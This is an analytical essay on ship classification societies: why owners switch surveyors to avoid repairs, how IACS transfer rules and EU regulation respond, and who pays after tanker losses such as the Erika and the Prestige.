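The early hull clubs provide some evidence that mutual insurance makes ships safer, since their members inspected one another's ships and expelled owners who neglected repairs. But the "rust-bucket clubs" were also mutual, so the effect seems to have depended on how carefully a club selected its members. Careful selection was easiest when the members were neighbours.

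Pooling weakens a club's incentive to prevent large claims much more than small ones. Suppose a club pays a tenth of whatever the clubs share. It bears all of a $10 million claim by one of its members. For a $100 million claim, it bears the first $10 million and a tenth of the other $90 million, or $19 million. For the $500 million claim, it also pays about a tenth of Hydra's deductible, so it bears roughly $29 million, or 6% of the claim, and preventing the claim would save others far more than it saved the club.

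Most claims are small enough for one club to pay alone. According to the Commission's figures for 1985 to 1995, 99% of claims by number and 82% by value fell within a single club's retention, which was then $5 million. The sharing formula also made a club with bad claims pay more in later years, so pooling did not remove the whole cost of carelessness.

One remedy would be a larger retention for clubs that insure substandard ships. It is unclear whether the Group ever adopted this or only discussed it, but the 2026/27 terms set a $10 million retention with no such distinction. The clubs have a similar penalty for undercutting, under which one club must bear up to $150 million alone.

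Mutual insurance probably gives clubs a strong reason to prevent the injuries and cargo damage that make up most of their claims. They have less reason to prevent the rare loss of a whole tanker, the kind of accident in which a sound hull, and so the class surveyor's work, matters most.

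## Why could owners escape strict surveyors by changing society?

Owners choose which classification society surveys their ships, so an owner who faces an expensive repair can ask another society to take the ship. Changing society to avoid repairs or strict surveys is called "class hopping". It puts pressure on every surveyor, including those whose clients never leave.

### Hops and ordinary transfers

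Owners also change society for ordinary reasons. A company that buys a second-hand tanker may move it to the society that classes the rest of its fleet, so that its managers deal with one set of rules. Two companies that merge may move all their ships to one society for the same reason. An owner may move for a lower fee, or use the threat of moving to negotiate one.

Whether a transfer counts as a hop depends on the owner's motive, which ship databases don't record. The same problem arises with flags. Ships began leaving Panama's registry faster after high detention rates in Chinese ports, but Lloyd's List's *No mass exodus from Panama registry yet despite China's inspection storm* could not establish whether the detentions were the cause, because owners also change flag for other reasons, such as a sale.

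The timing of a transfer and the repairs the new society requires reveal more about the owner's motive. If a ship leaves shortly before its special survey and the new society accepts its corroded frames, the owner probably moved to avoid repairs. If the new society requires the same repairs, the owner has not avoided them by moving.

### The owner's calculation

An owner gains by moving if:

*repairs avoided > cost of transfer + rise in premiums + rise in expected detention costs*

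"Repairs avoided" includes the income the ship would have lost while in the yard. The expected cost of detention is the probability of detention multiplied by its cost.

Suppose the Piraeus company's tanker reaches its special survey at twenty years old, and the company plans to scrap it three years later. The tanker's classification society requires 300 tonnes of new steel, while another would accept 60. The figures in this example are invented.

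| Over three years | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Steel avoided | 240 tonnes at $5,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Time in the yard avoided | 20 days at $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Transfer fees and entry survey | One payment | −$150,000 |
| Higher premiums | $80,000 a year | −$240,000 |
| Extra detentions | 10% a year, at $250,000 each | −$75,000 |
| **Gain from moving** | | **$1,135,000** |

These assumptions probably overstate what the owner would lose by changing society. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports an estimate by Survitec, a supplier of safety equipment, that one merchant ship in seven will probably be detained at least once in the next three years. The example assumes that the change adds roughly twice that risk. Premiums may not rise at all if the club approves the new society. They would have to rise by about $458,000 a year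 to cancel the owner's gain, more than the whole $300,000 advance call in the earlier example.

Charterers could more easily cancel the owner's gain from changing society. They could do so by paying about $1,100 a day less for the tanker, or roughly 5% of its earnings, because of the change. But charterers also benefit from cheap ships. *The Cost to Users of Substandard Shipping* (2001), which a shipbroker's research arm wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, cites the European Commission's view that older, low-quality tankers had tended to set the market rate. The gap in rates between tankers that oil companies approved and older single-hulled ones widened substantially only after the Erika sank.

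The result also depends on whether the owner avoids the repairs or postpones them. If the company had to do the same work three years later at the same price, and could borrow at 8%, the delay would be worth about $330,000, less than the $465,000 cost of moving. Changing society therefore pays best for a ship that is close to scrapping or sale, although an owner who is short of cash may move anyway.

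Uncertainty gives owners some reason to stay with a strict society. The chapter *The option to change the flag of a vessel* (2010) treats changing flag as an option to switch when the future is uncertain and switching back is costly. The chapter does not deal with class, but the same reasoning should apply. An owner who might later have to return to a strict society, and pay for the steel after all, would want a clear gain before leaving.

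High freight rates give owners reasons both to take more care and to put off maintenance. *On ship Detentions* (2023) starts from the expectation that owners take more care when earnings are high, because a detention then costs them more. The 2001 OECD study describes irresponsible owners who cut maintenance when rates are low, then don't catch up when rates rise because they are too concerned with keeping their ships trading. In the example, where each detention includes five lost days, doubling the tanker's earnings would increase the saving from less time in the yard by $400,000 and the expected cost of detention by only $30,000.

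### What owners save through poor maintenance

The OECD's *Competitive Advantages Obtained by Some Shipowners as a Result of Non-Observance* (1996) estimated how much owners could save by running ships below international standards. It compared the minimum cost of meeting basic safety standards with the minimum cost of keeping a ship operating, at late-1994 prices.

| Ship | Meets basic standards | Merely keeps running | Saving |
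|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk carrier about 20 years old | $3,250 a day | $2,750 a day | $500 a day |
| Product tanker built in 1990 | $3,750 a day | $3,100 a day | $650 a day |

The savings come to 13% of typical running costs for the bulk carrier and 15% for the tanker. The bulk carrier's owner would save $182,500 a year.

The same study gives an example of a similar bulk carrier that inspectors detain for 30.5 hours because of defective safety equipment. The owner loses about $16,100 in hire and related costs and pays $4,500 for temporary repairs. Running the ship below standard would save the owner that total in about 41 days. An owner caught once a year would still keep about $162,000 of the year's saving, so a detention of this length is a weak deterrent unless the owner also loses future charters because of it.

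The OECD calls its figures "purely indicative", and they cover more than the work of a classification society. Some of the saving can come from hiring fewer or lower-paid crew, so a lenient society could account for only part of it. Owners can also spend less without breaking any rules. For a large crude tanker built in 1985, the study puts technical expenses at $351 a day less under common practice than under good practice, a saving of nearly 30%.

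The 2001 study did not improve on these estimates. Its researchers had no access to the confidential accounts of companies that ran substandard ships. They also thought such ships varied too much for a simple cost comparison. One ship may have thin steel, while another has a sound hull but an untrained crew. There is good evidence that owners can save money, but the amount is much less certain.

### The society's calculation

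The society that demands 300 tonnes of steel may lose the ship and its fees. Suppose, again using invented figures, that it earns $60,000 a year from the tanker after paying its surveyors. If it accepts 60 tonnes instead, the annual chance that the tanker breaks up rises by one in 500. A break-up would do $500 million of damage, of which the society would bear $5 million in legal costs and lost business.

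Leniency then adds $1 million a year to the expected damage, but the society bears only $10,000 of it. The society does better by keeping the client unless it would itself lose more than $30 million if the ship broke up. If the owner has ten such ships and threatens to move them all to another society, that threshold rises to $300 million.

The 2001 OECD study supports the assumption that the society's share is small. In its example of a 25-year-old bulk carrier lost with all 25 crew, the society's costs would usually be limited to higher insurance premiums and business lost through bad publicity. According to the study, little of that publicity would probably spread beyond shipping, and few owners would probably leave, since careful owners choose a society whose standards they trust.

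Shipowners also limit their own exposure. Vuillemey argues in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* that shipping firms have put ships in one-ship companies and registered them under flags of convenience largely to evade regulation and liability. The owner and the society can therefore agree on a cheap survey while most of the risk falls on the crew, the insurers and people on the coast.

### Why one strict society is not enough

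A strict society may lose the ship without making it any safer. Suppose the tanker's owner can choose between two societies. If both require 300 tonnes, the owner must replace the steel or stop trading. If only one does, the owner moves the tanker to the other and sails with the old frames, and the strict society loses $60,000 a year. Each society therefore has little reason to stay strict if it expects the other to be lenient. Both might prefer that neither relaxed its standards, but each can win ships by being slightly more lenient than the other.

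Owners find it harder to escape a strict surveyor if rival societies apply the same standard, including to ships that arrive with repairs outstanding. IACS's rules on transfers are meant to achieve this among its members. Escape is also harder if insurers, charterers and port inspectors penalise ships with weak certificates, because lenient societies then lose clients.

Because IACS rules bind only its members, owners could escape them by moving to a society outside IACS. According to the 2001 OECD study, 46 other organisations offered classification and would accept ships whose class an IACS member had suspended. The study warned that stricter transfer rules inside IACS could encourage owners of poor ships to move to these societies.

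According to Lloyd's Register figures in that study, societies outside IACS classed 51% of the world's ships but only 7% of its tonnage, so their average ship was about a fourteenth the size of the average ship in an IACS society. Many were presumably small vessels whose owners never needed an IACS certificate, so the 51% doesn't show how many owners changed society to escape strict surveyors. The owner of a large crude tanker would find it harder to leave IACS, because standard charters and cargo insurance terms specify a ship classed by an IACS member.

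An owner trying to avoid a strict surveyor may still find a lenient one inside IACS. The OECD study cites the European Commission's finding that standards seemed to vary between IACS members, and even within a single society. An owner might get an easier survey by booking it at another port, which would leave no change of society for anyone to notice. Critics who complained that changing society was too easy pointed to the Erika, which had been classed by four societies at different times, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*.

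### Which ships move?

The most direct statistical evidence comes from *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011), which used six years of port inspection data on 7,500 vessels. Its bivariate probit model jointly estimates the chances that a vessel changes flag and that it changes class, allowing for hidden factors that affect both, such as an owner's habit of looking for the easiest regulator.

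Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and class. Ships that had changed before were also more likely to do so, which suggests that some owners move repeatedly.

We would expect this if owners change societies to avoid repairs, but other explanations also fit. An owner may sell a neglected ship to a company that uses another society. A strict society may also have forced the ship out, in which case the transfer shows that its surveyors were doing their job.

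Cariou and Wolff started from the idea that an owner might change flag or society for a slightly different reason, to attract fewer port inspections. That owner needs a society with a better record, while an owner who wants to avoid repairs needs a more lenient one. A well-regarded society with an undemanding local surveyor would best serve both purposes. Researchers would need to compare the repairs that the old and new societies required for the same ship to find out how often owners manage this, and those details are in the societies' own files.

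A ship's classification society helps predict whether inspectors will detain it. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, studied 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region. The ship's age contributed 40% to the explanation of detentions, its recognised organisation 31% and the place of inspection 17%. Some societies may do poor surveys, or owners of poor ships may favour certain societies. Both probably happen together, and the percentages do not separate their effects.

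### The case for letting societies compete

Competition also has benefits. An owner who orders a gas carrier can choose a society whose engineers know that type of ship well, and a society that can lose clients has a reason to keep its fees down and answer quickly. Surveyors can be wrong about how much steel a ship needs, and an owner with no alternative would have to pay for the mistake. According to the 2001 OECD study, the societies most committed to removing unsafe ships do the most research into the causes of accidents. A society with guaranteed clients might do less of this research.

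Societies can also compete on reputation. The 1996 OECD study described a two-tier market and reported a common belief that the leading societies would grow stronger at the expense of the rest. An owner who wants good charters and fewer port inspections has reason to pay for a respected certificate. Port authorities have made reputations easier to compare. *Flag and Class* (Laursen, 2012) reported a new "name and shame" list of societies from the Paris Memorandum.

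A society's place on these lists depends on what port inspectors can see. In German ports, inspectors find deficiencies on about half of the ships they inspect and detain about 4%, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*. They can easily find a missing fire hose during a port call, but not thin frames inside a ballast tank. A society could therefore pass ships with badly corroded steel for years and keep a good record.

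Insurers could examine ships more closely, but they also compete for owners. The 2001 OECD study found that weak insurance markets had made insurers less selective, so owners of "manifestly substandard vessels" could get cover. Some clubs inspected ships before accepting them, while others asked only for proof that the ship met class requirements. If a club asked only for this proof and accepted certificates from both lenient and strict societies, an owner could get cover with either.

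## What did IACS and the European Union change after the Erika and the Prestige?

Most of the reforms began with the Erika, which broke up on 12 December 1999 while holding a certificate from RINA, the Italian member of IACS. By late January IACS had called a special meeting. According to Marine Link's *Inspection Groups Mull Changes* (2000), IACS chairman Hans Payer said the ideas under discussion included tougher surveys for old tankers and a system for sending port inspectors' reports straight to the classification societies.

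The IACS council met in Hamburg on 16 February 2000, according to a chronology by IACS (2024). ABS had proposed limiting transfers between societies for ships over fifteen years old and sending two surveyors to special surveys from that age. Marine Link's *Bureau Veritas To Suggest Safety Rules To French Government* reported that RINA supported the proposals. A limit on transfers would have given each society fewer chances to win old ships from the others, but it would also have made it harder for its own clients to threaten to leave.

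Charterers also addressed this problem. A French government round table on 10 February led to a charter of good practice for the industry. According to Marine Link, charterers would accept a ship over fourteen years old only if the same society had classed it for at least two years. An owner who switched an old tanker to another society to avoid repairs would lose these charterers' business for two years, which could easily cost more than the repairs. It is unclear how many charterers followed the rule.

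RINA also reviewed its own fleet, and by the end of March it had withdrawn class from 22 ships totalling 394,100 gross tons, according to Marine Link's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). They included six oil tankers and two bulk carriers, all more than 25 years old. A RINA spokesman said the society had barred ships whose owners were unwilling or unable to reach a high enough standard. The ships can't all have deteriorated in three months, so RINA had probably been accepting some of them in a condition it would no longer tolerate. Losing class didn't force a ship out of use, because its owner could repair it or look for another society instead of scrapping it.

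IACS also disciplined the Polish register, removing its associate status in June 2000 after investigating the sinking of the ship Leader L, which had killed eighteen people that March.

### How old are the transfer rules?

IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class*, known as PR1A, is dated July 2009, but its main rules are older. The European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2000), a summary of a legislative proposal from March 2000, describes a Transfer of Class Agreement that IACS members had already adopted. The agreement barred a ship's new society from issuing certificates until all overdue surveys and conditions of class had been dealt with.

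IACS strengthened its transfer of class agreement from 1 July 2001. According to Gulf News' *IACS enforces revision of transfer of class agreement*, the society a ship was moving to now had a right to the ship's full classification history, including measurements of steel thickness. IACS also set minimum entry surveys for older ships. It called the changes one of its most important contributions to the fight against substandard ships, but noted that most ships that changed society were not substandard.

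IACS merely reissued PR1A in July 2009, during a review of all its procedures, according to its *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2024). The 2025 edition gives the date of every later version.

| Version | Approved | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev. 0 | July 2009 | July 2009 | Reissue of the existing procedure |
| Rev. 1 | June 2012 | July 2013 | Losing society must supply thickness measurements and its limits on wastage |
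| Rev. 2 | October 2013 | January 2014 | Gaining society may accept the losing society's tank tests |
| Rev. 3 | February 2015 | July 2015 | Check of anchors and chains often unnecessary on entry |
| Rev. 4 | July 2015 | July 2016 | Owner must supply documents on unconventional designs |
| Rev. 5 | January 2016 | July 2016 | Alternative to entering gas carriers' cargo tanks |
| Rev. 6 | January 2019 | July 2019 | Similar alternative for some chemical tankers; clearer scope |
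| Rev. 7 | May 2019 | July 2020 | "Condition of class" replaces "recommendation" |
| Corr. 1 | December 2020 | Not stated | Correction of an error in Rev. 7 |
| Rev. 8 | April 2021 | January 2022 | Gaining society must also report certificates for a single voyage to a survey port |
| Rev. 9 | August 2023 | July 2024 | Chemical tanker alternative extended to some oil tankers |
| Rev. 10 | October 2024 | January 2026 | Extra plans for passenger ships |
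| Rev. 11 | November 2024 | January 2026 | Clearer wording on which societies the procedure covers |

Some losing societies had sent the report of the last special survey without the thickness measurements, arguing that the owner should provide them, and Revision 1 closed that gap. Five later revisions (2, 3, 5, 6 and 9) let the gaining society skip or replace part of an entry survey for practical reasons. For example, a gas carrier in service rarely empties its cargo tanks of gas, so surveyors can't easily go inside. But since 2012 IACS has mostly adjusted the procedure without making it much harder for an owner to change society.

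### A transfer step by step

Suppose the Piraeus company's tanker is seventeen years old and the permanent repair to its ballast tank is overdue. Instead of making the repair, the company asks another IACS member to class the ship. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets out the following steps, which later revisions kept.

1. The company applies in writing and authorises the gaining society to obtain the ship's status from the losing society. The gaining society immediately tells the company in writing what it must do to enter class.
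2. The gaining society has two working days to notify the losing society. The losing society then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class, with their due dates. For a tanker it also sends the latest report on the condition of the hull.
3. The losing society's surveyor checks that the company has completed the overdue repair. If the tanker were under fifteen, the gaining society would do this.
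4. The gaining society surveys the hull and machinery, even if the records show that every survey is up to date.
5. The gaining society gives Liberia, the flag state, three working days to send any further instructions.
6. The gaining society issues an interim certificate of class, which allows the tanker to trade. The certificate or the ship's survey record lists any conditions that are not yet due. Within a month the gaining society must report back to the losing society on what it did about each overdue item.
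7. The gaining society reviews the ship's full survey records before it finally accepts the tanker into class. It confirms the date to Liberia within a month.

The losing society has a month to provide the full records, so the tanker may be trading under its interim certificate before anyone at the gaining society has read them. If an overdue condition is discovered after the gaining society has issued the certificate, the owner must deal with it at the first port of call. If the owner doesn't, the gaining society must withdraw the certificate, unless the ship goes directly to a suitable port for the work.

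If the losing society does not reply within three working days, the gaining society can rely on a copy of the ship's status that the owner provides. This prevents the losing society from blocking a transfer by delay, but for a time the gaining society depends on a document from the owner, who has the most reason to hide problems.

The hull survey in step 4 depends on the ship's age.

| Age of ship | Minimum hull survey on entry |
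|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Annual survey |
| 5 to 10 years | Annual survey and a selection of ballast spaces |
| 10 to 20 years | Annual survey and a selection of ballast and cargo spaces |
| 15 to 20 years, for tankers and bulk carriers under the Enhanced Survey Programme | The scope of an intermediate or special survey, whichever is due next |
| 20 years and over | The scope of a special survey |

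The Enhanced Survey Programme is a set of more detailed hull surveys for tankers and bulk carriers. At seventeen years old, the tanker would probably need an intermediate survey. The gaining society can reuse the losing society's thickness measurements if they are recent enough, but it must check some of them itself.

### The stricter rule at fifteen years

A ship fifteen years or older can't transfer to another classification society until its current society is satisfied with any overdue repairs it required. An owner told to replace twenty frames in a ballast tank therefore can't switch to a society that would accept five. For a younger ship, the new society judges the repairs. It is supposed to follow the current society's instructions, but it also has an incentive to please its new client.

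IACS may have introduced this division of work in the reforms of 2000 and 2001, when ABS wanted to limit transfers from the same age. The date is unclear, but none of the revisions since July 2009 introduced it.

Accident figures offer some support for an age limit. The European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000) counted 77 tanker losses between January 1992 and March 1999. Ships more than 20 years old accounted for 60 of these, or 78%, but made up about 41% of the world's oil tankers in 1999. Old tankers may also have had worse crews or carried riskier cargoes, so the figures don't show how many of the losses corroded steel caused.

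Fifteen years is still an arbitrary cut-off, and one large flag state has abandoned it. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025) applies PR1A, except that the losing society must clear the overdue items on a ship of any age before the gaining society issues an interim certificate. Owners under the Liberian flag therefore no longer get an easier check on overdue repairs by transferring a ship at fourteen.

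Ships can hold class with two societies at once, so an owner might also try to join a lenient society before leaving a strict one. Türk Loydu's *TL-Procedural Requirements* (2024), which incorporates IACS's procedures, applies the same fifteen-year rule when a ship leaves an arrangement in which both societies survey it independently. The second society must also refuse a ship that has overdue surveys or conditions when the arrangement starts.

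### What an owner can still avoid

PR1A stops an owner from switching societies to avoid overdue repairs. An item counts as overdue only if its deadline has passed when the losing society receives the gaining society's request. If the Piraeus company applies to transfer in May and has a repair due on 30 June, it can switch before doing the work. The repair requirement still applies after the transfer, with the same deadline, but the new society's surveyor will decide whether the work is good enough.

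An owner gains more by changing societies before the strict surveyor has inspected the steel. If the owner moves the ship before the special survey at which its current society would have required 300 tonnes of new steel, that society has no condition for the steel to pass on to the new one. A twenty-year-old ship must still have a thorough survey when it enters the new society, but the owner can choose who carries it out.

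When a ship changes classification societies, the losing society must give the gaining society its past thickness measurements and the wastage limits it applied to the ship. If a tanker later broke up, investigators could see that the gaining society had known about the thin steel. This should deter the worst decisions, but it won't settle honest disagreements about how long a worn frame will last.

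IACS relies partly on rival societies to enforce the procedure. If the losing society has clear grounds to believe that the gaining society broke the rules, it must raise the matter and try to resolve it. If the two can't agree, IACS has a complaints procedure. The losing society has a reason to look closely because it has lost a client, but it may hesitate to start a dispute with a society whose ships it hopes to win later.

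PR1A binds only societies subject to audits under IACS's quality scheme. A society outside the scheme can accept the tanker even if its repairs have not been done. The procedure also stops applying six months after a society withdraws a ship's class, although IACS has a separate procedure for ships that enter class by other routes.

Within these rules the societies still compete for transfers. In a brochure that also explains the fifteen-year rule, the Croatian society CRS tells owners that they will pay nothing extra to transfer and that, as a small society, it gives them individual attention. ABS's *Transfer of Class FAQs* describes stricter entry checks than IACS requires. For ships over fifteen years old, an ABS surveyor does a free preliminary inspection before the transfer starts. Ships over twenty years old and above 80,000 deadweight tonnes need approval from ABS's chief surveyor.

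### Quality audits and common hull rules

In 1991, eight years before the Erika sank, IACS agreed on a scheme for auditing its members' quality systems. The scheme checks whether a society follows its own procedures and IACS's. For example, auditors can find out whether the society trained a surveyor properly or issued a certificate before an entry survey was complete. They are less likely to notice that the surveyor judged a corroded frame too leniently.

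IACS also has procedures for the evidence from hull surveys. One covers thickness measurement, which specialist firms often carry out. Another requires a society to report when it cancels its approval of such a firm, which makes it harder for the firm to keep working with other societies.

In December 2005 IACS adopted common structural rules for bulk carriers and double-hulled oil tankers, and members applied them from April 2006. The rules set a shared minimum for hull strength. Without that minimum, a shipyard could save steel by choosing the society whose rules allowed the lightest design, much as the owner of an old tanker could look for a lenient surveyor. IACS later adopted a single set of rules for both types of ship, in force since July 2015. The rules apply to new ships, so they did not strengthen old tankers already at sea.

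### The European Union's rules for societies

The European Commission did not want to leave the matter to IACS or the IMO. In a communication of March 2000, it complained that the IMO had no proper means of checking how states applied its rules. The Commission had also learned from the Amoco Cadiz spill of 1978. It had proposed an ambitious programme afterwards, but most of it led only to declarations, partly because binding measures needed the agreement of every member state. By 2000 such measures needed only a qualified majority.

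One proposal would amend a 1994 directive on societies that carry out surveys for member states. It would make the main rules of IACS's transfer agreement compulsory for every society that the European Union recognised, including those outside IACS. Recognised societies would have to report overdue surveys and conditions of class to port inspectors, and could no longer use part-time or outside surveyors for statutory work. The Commission would be able to suspend or withdraw their recognition. The new rules took effect in July 2003, eight months after the Prestige broke up.

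In April 2009 the European Union replaced this directive with two laws. Directive 2009/15/EC governs how member states work with the societies they authorise, including the societies' minimum liability to those states. Regulation 391/2009 governs the societies themselves.

- A member state may delegate statutory surveys only to a society that the Commission has recognised.
- The Commission must assess each recognised society at least every two years. The European Maritime Safety Agency inspects societies' offices on its behalf.
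- The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover, over three years, from the activities that the regulation covers. It can also withdraw recognition.
- Recognised societies must set up and maintain an independent body to assess and certify their quality systems.
- When a ship changes society, the losing society must hand over its complete history file. PR1A cites the regulation as the reason for the flag state's three working days.

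The fine could significantly increase a society's incentive to be strict. In the earlier invented example, a broken tanker would cost the society $5 million, and being strict was profitable only if that loss exceeded $30 million. If the society had $500 million of turnover from the relevant activities, the maximum fine would add $25 million and raise the loss to the break-even point. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum after every such accident, which is unlikely.

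It is unclear whether the Commission has ever fined a society under the regulation, but there is better evidence that it has applied pressure without a fine. From 2019, its transport department questioned dual class, in which two societies share the work on one ship. The department thought the societies did not define their responsibilities clearly enough while the ship was under construction.

A majority of IACS's survey panel thought the existing procedure was adequate, and IACS amended it only slightly in 2019. The Commission was not satisfied. IACS revised the procedure again in 2020, received another letter in June 2022 and met officials in Brussels in October 2023. The Commission then set what IACS called a "strict deadline". In June 2024 IACS approved a version that specified which plans the second society must approve and included a model agreement between the two societies and the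 shipyard.

The Commission had a quicker effect on transfers. It was concerned that essential safety plans, such as those for fire control, were not always available after passenger ships changed society. IACS proposed a change to PR1A in June 2024 and approved it in October, but it took effect only in January 2026. The power to withdraw recognition probably helped in both cases, since few societies could afford to lose work for European flags.

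### When strict certifiers look like a cartel

On 29 January 2008 European Commission competition officials raided IACS's secretariat and the head offices of five members: Bureau Veritas, Det Norske Veritas, Germanischer Lloyd, Lloyd's Register and RINA. They were investigating whether IACS had restricted competition. Eight years earlier, the Commission had proposed making IACS's transfer rules compulsory for recognised societies.

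IACS discourages lenient surveys by setting common minimum rules, making members follow them and excluding societies that fall short, but established businesses could use the same methods to keep out competitors. Cargo insurance terms and standard charters favour IACS members, so even a competent society outside the association could struggle to win large ships.

The case, number 39416, ended in October 2009 without a finding that IACS had broken the law. IACS's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission* sets out the changes it promised.

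IACS agreed to have one class of member and ten published criteria for joining, including enough qualified staff, independence from shipowners and shipbuilders, and compliance with its quality scheme. A society that met every criterion except a record of contributing to IACS's technical work could join, but it would get voting rights only after three years, and only if it contributed adequately. An independent board would hear appeals against refusal, suspension or expulsion.

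Societies outside IACS also gained access to its work. They could join its technical working groups and copy its rules into their own without paying. IACS would publish the rules and the background to them at the same time as it gave them to members, which is why the history of PR1A is public. The July 2009 reissue may also be connected with the case, because IACS had promised to publish its revised quality requirements by 1 July that year.

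IACS settled, but it said the investigation had caused "very heavy expenditure" on lawyers and management time and seriously delayed some of its technical work. Its council held eight extraordinary meetings between February 2008 and October 2009, compared with nine in the previous forty years.

The Indian register soon joined, in June 2010, followed by the Croatian register in May 2011 and the Polish register a month later. The Polish register had lost its associate status after the Leader L sank. It may well have improved in eleven years, and the published criteria required IACS to judge it on its current abilities. But a group that must give reasons and face an appeal will probably find it harder to exclude a society it only suspects of leniency.

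In the settlement, IACS also agreed to have independent certification bodies audit the societies. Previously it used its own auditors, so the association was checking its own members. The new auditors could also audit societies outside IACS. Each society chooses its own certification body, much as a shipowner chooses a society. IACS promised procedures to make these bodies apply its minimum requirements consistently, but a society that dislikes a strict auditor can still look for another.

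## Who pays when a ship's certificate was wrong?

After a tanker spill, the owner and its club pay first, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. A fund financed by oil companies pays next, up to a second limit. People on the coast and their governments bear the rest. The classification society usually pays little or nothing. RINA, which classed the Erika, paid €35.8 million, and ABS, which classed the Prestige, has so far paid no damages.

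### Small fees and large losses

Societies do settle smaller claims. *The Wire*, a newsletter from ITIC, which insures societies against liability, describes several. In one, a ship changed societies at the end of 2015, and four years later the new society found that some of the glass on board lacked the required safety rating. The former society helped pay for new glass because its surveyor should have noticed the problem. In another, a society and a naval architect both overlooked the society's own advice to strengthen a design for pilot boats. Nine boats cracked, and the society paid part of the $450,000 repair bill.

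Contracts protect societies from larger claims. ITIC advises them to include a limit on liability, a deadline for claims and an indemnity, under which the client covers claims that others bring against the society. An indemnity is worth little if the client can't pay. In one case, an explosion killed two crew members, and their families sued the ship's owner and its classification society. The owner refused to honour its indemnity and later filed for bankruptcy. The society spent $1 million on the case and contributed to a settlement.

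American judges have also considered the size of the fee. In *Sundance Cruises*, the 1993 appeal mentioned earlier, the owner of a cruise ship that sank after hitting a rock sued ABS for $264 million. ABS had charged $85,000. The court thought the gap was strong evidence that the parties had not intended ABS to carry that risk. It also held that an owner cannot treat a class certificate as a guarantee that its ship is sound. Keeping the ship seaworthy is the owner's "non-delegable" duty, which means the owner can hire others to do the work but stays responsible if they do it badly.

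This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute between a society and its client, but it is less convincing when the claimant is a cargo owner or a fisherman, who had no say in the fee or the contract.

### Outsiders who relied on the survey

The leading English case is *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine*, usually known as the Nicholas H after the ship, a bulk carrier. In 1986 the ship developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai called for permanent repairs in dry dock but accepted temporary ones after the owner objected. The ship sailed and sank within days, with cargo worth about $6.2 million. Because the law limited the shipowner's liability by the ship's tonnage, the cargo owners recovered about $500,000 from the owner and sued the society for the rest.

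In 1995 the House of Lords ruled for the society by four to one. The majority assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the cargo owners could have foreseen loss, but decided that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to make the society liable. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, relied on several points:

- International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who insured on that basis. A claim against the society would upset the division.
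- Societies would need their own insurance against such claims and would pass the cost to shipowners, which would add a further layer of cover and litigation.
- Societies worked for the safety of everyone at sea, and the threat of claims might make them defensive, for example by refusing to survey badly damaged ships.

Lord Lloyd dissented. He considered it an ordinary case of physical damage, in which a surveyor with the power to keep a cracked ship in port had let it sail. The facts partly support him, because the surveyor gave way to pressure from the owner, and a more defensive surveyor would have sent the ship to dry dock.

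Spain made a more limited argument against ABS. It sued in New York in May 2003 for $5 billion, according to ITIC, and argued that a society has a duty not to act recklessly towards coastal states that a badly classed ship could foreseeably harm. The trial court rejected this as an "unwarranted expansion" of liability and thought it inconsistent with the shipowner's non-delegable duty. In August 2012 the appeal court upheld the result because Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless. It did not decide whether societies owe coastal states this duty, and Spain did not appeal further, so the question is still open in American law.

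### How the pollution conventions divide the bill

Under the Civil Liability Convention of 1992, the owner of a tanker must pay for oil pollution even if nobody was at fault, with narrow exceptions such as war. In return, the convention caps what the owner owes. The unit is the special drawing right (SDR), which the International Monetary Fund values daily from a basket of currencies. In 2002 the cap was 3 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 420 SDR for each further ton, up to a maximum. For the Prestige, at 42,820 gross tons, the formula gives:

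*3,000,000 + 420 × (42,820 − 5,000) = 18,884,400 SDR*

The cap came to about €22.8 million and does not depend on the amount of damage. An owner loses this protection only if it meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result.

A second convention created the 1992 Fund, one of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds). It collects contributions from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in member states. In 2002 the Fund topped up the owner's payment to a total of 135 million SDR, or €171.5 million for the Prestige. By June 2005 victims had claimed about €843 million, according to IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2005). Governments have since raised both limits and added a Supplementary Fund for states that choose to join it. Up to $1 billion is now available, according to IOPC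 Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The Civil Liability Convention also "channels" claims to the owner. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer, the ship's manager, salvors or anyone else who performs services for the ship, unless that person caused the damage intentionally or recklessly, which is the same test that removes the owner's liability cap. This means they don't all have to insure against the same spill. The convention does not mention classification societies, so courts have had to decide whether a survey is a service for the ship.

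### From the Erika to the Prestige

Experts appointed by the French courts blamed the loss of the Erika on severe corrosion in its ballast tanks, which RINA should have been able to detect in its 1999 surveys. In September 2012 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld RINA's liability. It accepted that the convention can protect a classification society because the society performs services for the ship, but held that RINA had lost that protection by acting recklessly. RINA's €35.8 million was about 7% of the damage, which ITIC puts at roughly €500 million.

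ABS has since used part of that judgment to defend itself against claims over the Prestige. France sued it in Bordeaux in April 2010, and the 1992 Fund followed in October 2012. ABS argued that if the convention protects classification societies, its time limit applies too, so nobody can sue them more than six years after the accident. In February 2025 the Bordeaux court agreed and dismissed both claims as too late.

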